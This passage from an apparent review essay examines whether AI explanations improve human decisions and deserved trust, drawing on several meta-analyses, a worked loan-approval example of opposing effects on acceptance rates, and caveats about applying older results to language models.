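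Experiments outside the collection don't support a strict rule either. Marusich's participants were told after every decision whether they had been right, but written explanations still didn't make them more accurate. In the maze tasks, a drawn route reduced overreliance even though feedback stopped after the practice phase. That practice may have been enough to teach people how to use the route, so the maze results are stronger evidence against a need for constant feedback than against a need to learn.

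Feedback is also much poorer in many jobs than in a laboratory. In nearly all the conditions with feedback, people received it after every decision. A loan officer may wait a year to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and she gets no feedback on the applicants she rejects. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback can obstruct learning. The collection says little about learning over a longer period, because the median condition had 30 decisions and most people took part in a single session. (The objection that long runs of similar tasks are tedious applies to some of these experiments too.)

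### Trust without a test of accuracy

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The interval is narrow, from 0.17 to 0.22, so there is little doubt that the average link is positive. But the link is weak. Squaring the correlation shows that only about 4% of the variation in trust is associated with variation in explainability.

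The correlation between explainability and trust doesn't show whether the trust is deserved, because it doesn't take into account how reliable the systems are. Suppose one bank's system is right on 90% of applications and another's on 60%. If both banks add fluent explanations and officers' trust in each system rises by the same amount, explainability and trust will be correlated, but officers at the second bank may trust a poor system more than they should. To show that explanations produce deserved trust, studies would have to find that trust rises more for the better system, or more for right recommendations than for wrong ones.

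Most of the studies also measured trust with questionnaires. Someone can give a system a high rating and still overrule it, or follow it because checking takes too long. If a study measures explainability by asking people how well they understood the system, people who already trust it may rate it higher on both trust and explainability.

### How far the results apply to language models

These analyses mostly cover systems that sort cases into categories. Haag included only tasks with right and wrong answers, and excluded estimates on a continuous scale and experiments in which people predicted the AI's output. The explanations were feature-based, counterfactual or example-based, with no separate category for narratives. The experiments in Vaccaro's 2024 analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023. They and the studies of trust mostly used older kinds of AI.

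In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since pooled experiments on generative AI only, using language-model agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53), but in the 171 cases where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (−0.35). This pattern is broadly the same as with older systems.

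Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI explained its advice (p = 0.002), although the paper reports no such link between explanations and synergy. This is the most favourable pooled result for explanations so far, and it may reflect the better explanations that language models write. But if the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, persuasive explanations could produce the same result by making people agree with it more often, without helping them spot its errors.

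The comparison is also exploratory. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, for instance, so explanations would appear to help if the experiments that included explanations were less likely to recruit crowdworkers. The researchers tested many such features separately and did not correct for the number of tests. They also want larger independent checks of the agents' work, including how the agents classified each experiment. Explanations may be especially hard to classify, because a chatbot's ordinary reply often includes reasons that the experimenters did not intend as a treatment.

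### What an average can hide

A near-zero effect on accuracy may mean that explanations did nothing, or that they did a lot of good and an equal amount of harm. When a decision has two possible answers, the change in accuracy is

change = p × (change in H) − (1 − p) × (change in F)

where p is the AI's accuracy, and H and F are again the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations. Suppose a loan system is right on 70 of every 100 applications, and explanations raise H from 80% to 86% and F from 50% to 64%. Officers gain 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 correct decisions and lose 0.3 × 14 = 4.2. Accuracy stays at 71%, and a meta-analysis would record an effect of zero. Yet d' has fallen from 0.84 to 0.72 and c from −0.42 to −0.72, so the officers have become worse at judging the advice and much readier to accept it.

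Real experiments show similar opposing effects. Explanations helped the medical students when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. An average can mislead even when such effects don't cancel out. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The average improved because people followed more of the right advice. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

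The balance between gains and losses depends on how accurate the AI is. Haag could not test whether accuracy explained the differences between studies, because too few of them reported it or it varied too little. Average accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. In the preprint of the 2024 analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as radiology and bail, a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth including even if average accuracy falls.

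Researchers could avoid some of these problems by pooling H and F separately. *Beyond AI advice* did this in its reanalysis, but its ten datasets are few compared with Haag's. To do the same for the whole field, researchers would need most papers to report results separately for right and wrong advice, or to release each participant's decisions.

The meta-analyses pooled only accuracy, other measures of performance, or trust, so none measured whether people considered another answer. Haag notes that accuracy also leaves out decision time, mental effort and longer-term learning. Future experiments could easily ask everyone, after the decision, which other answer they had thought most likely and what evidence would have changed their mind. If enough researchers used the same questions, a later meta-analysis could pool the replies.
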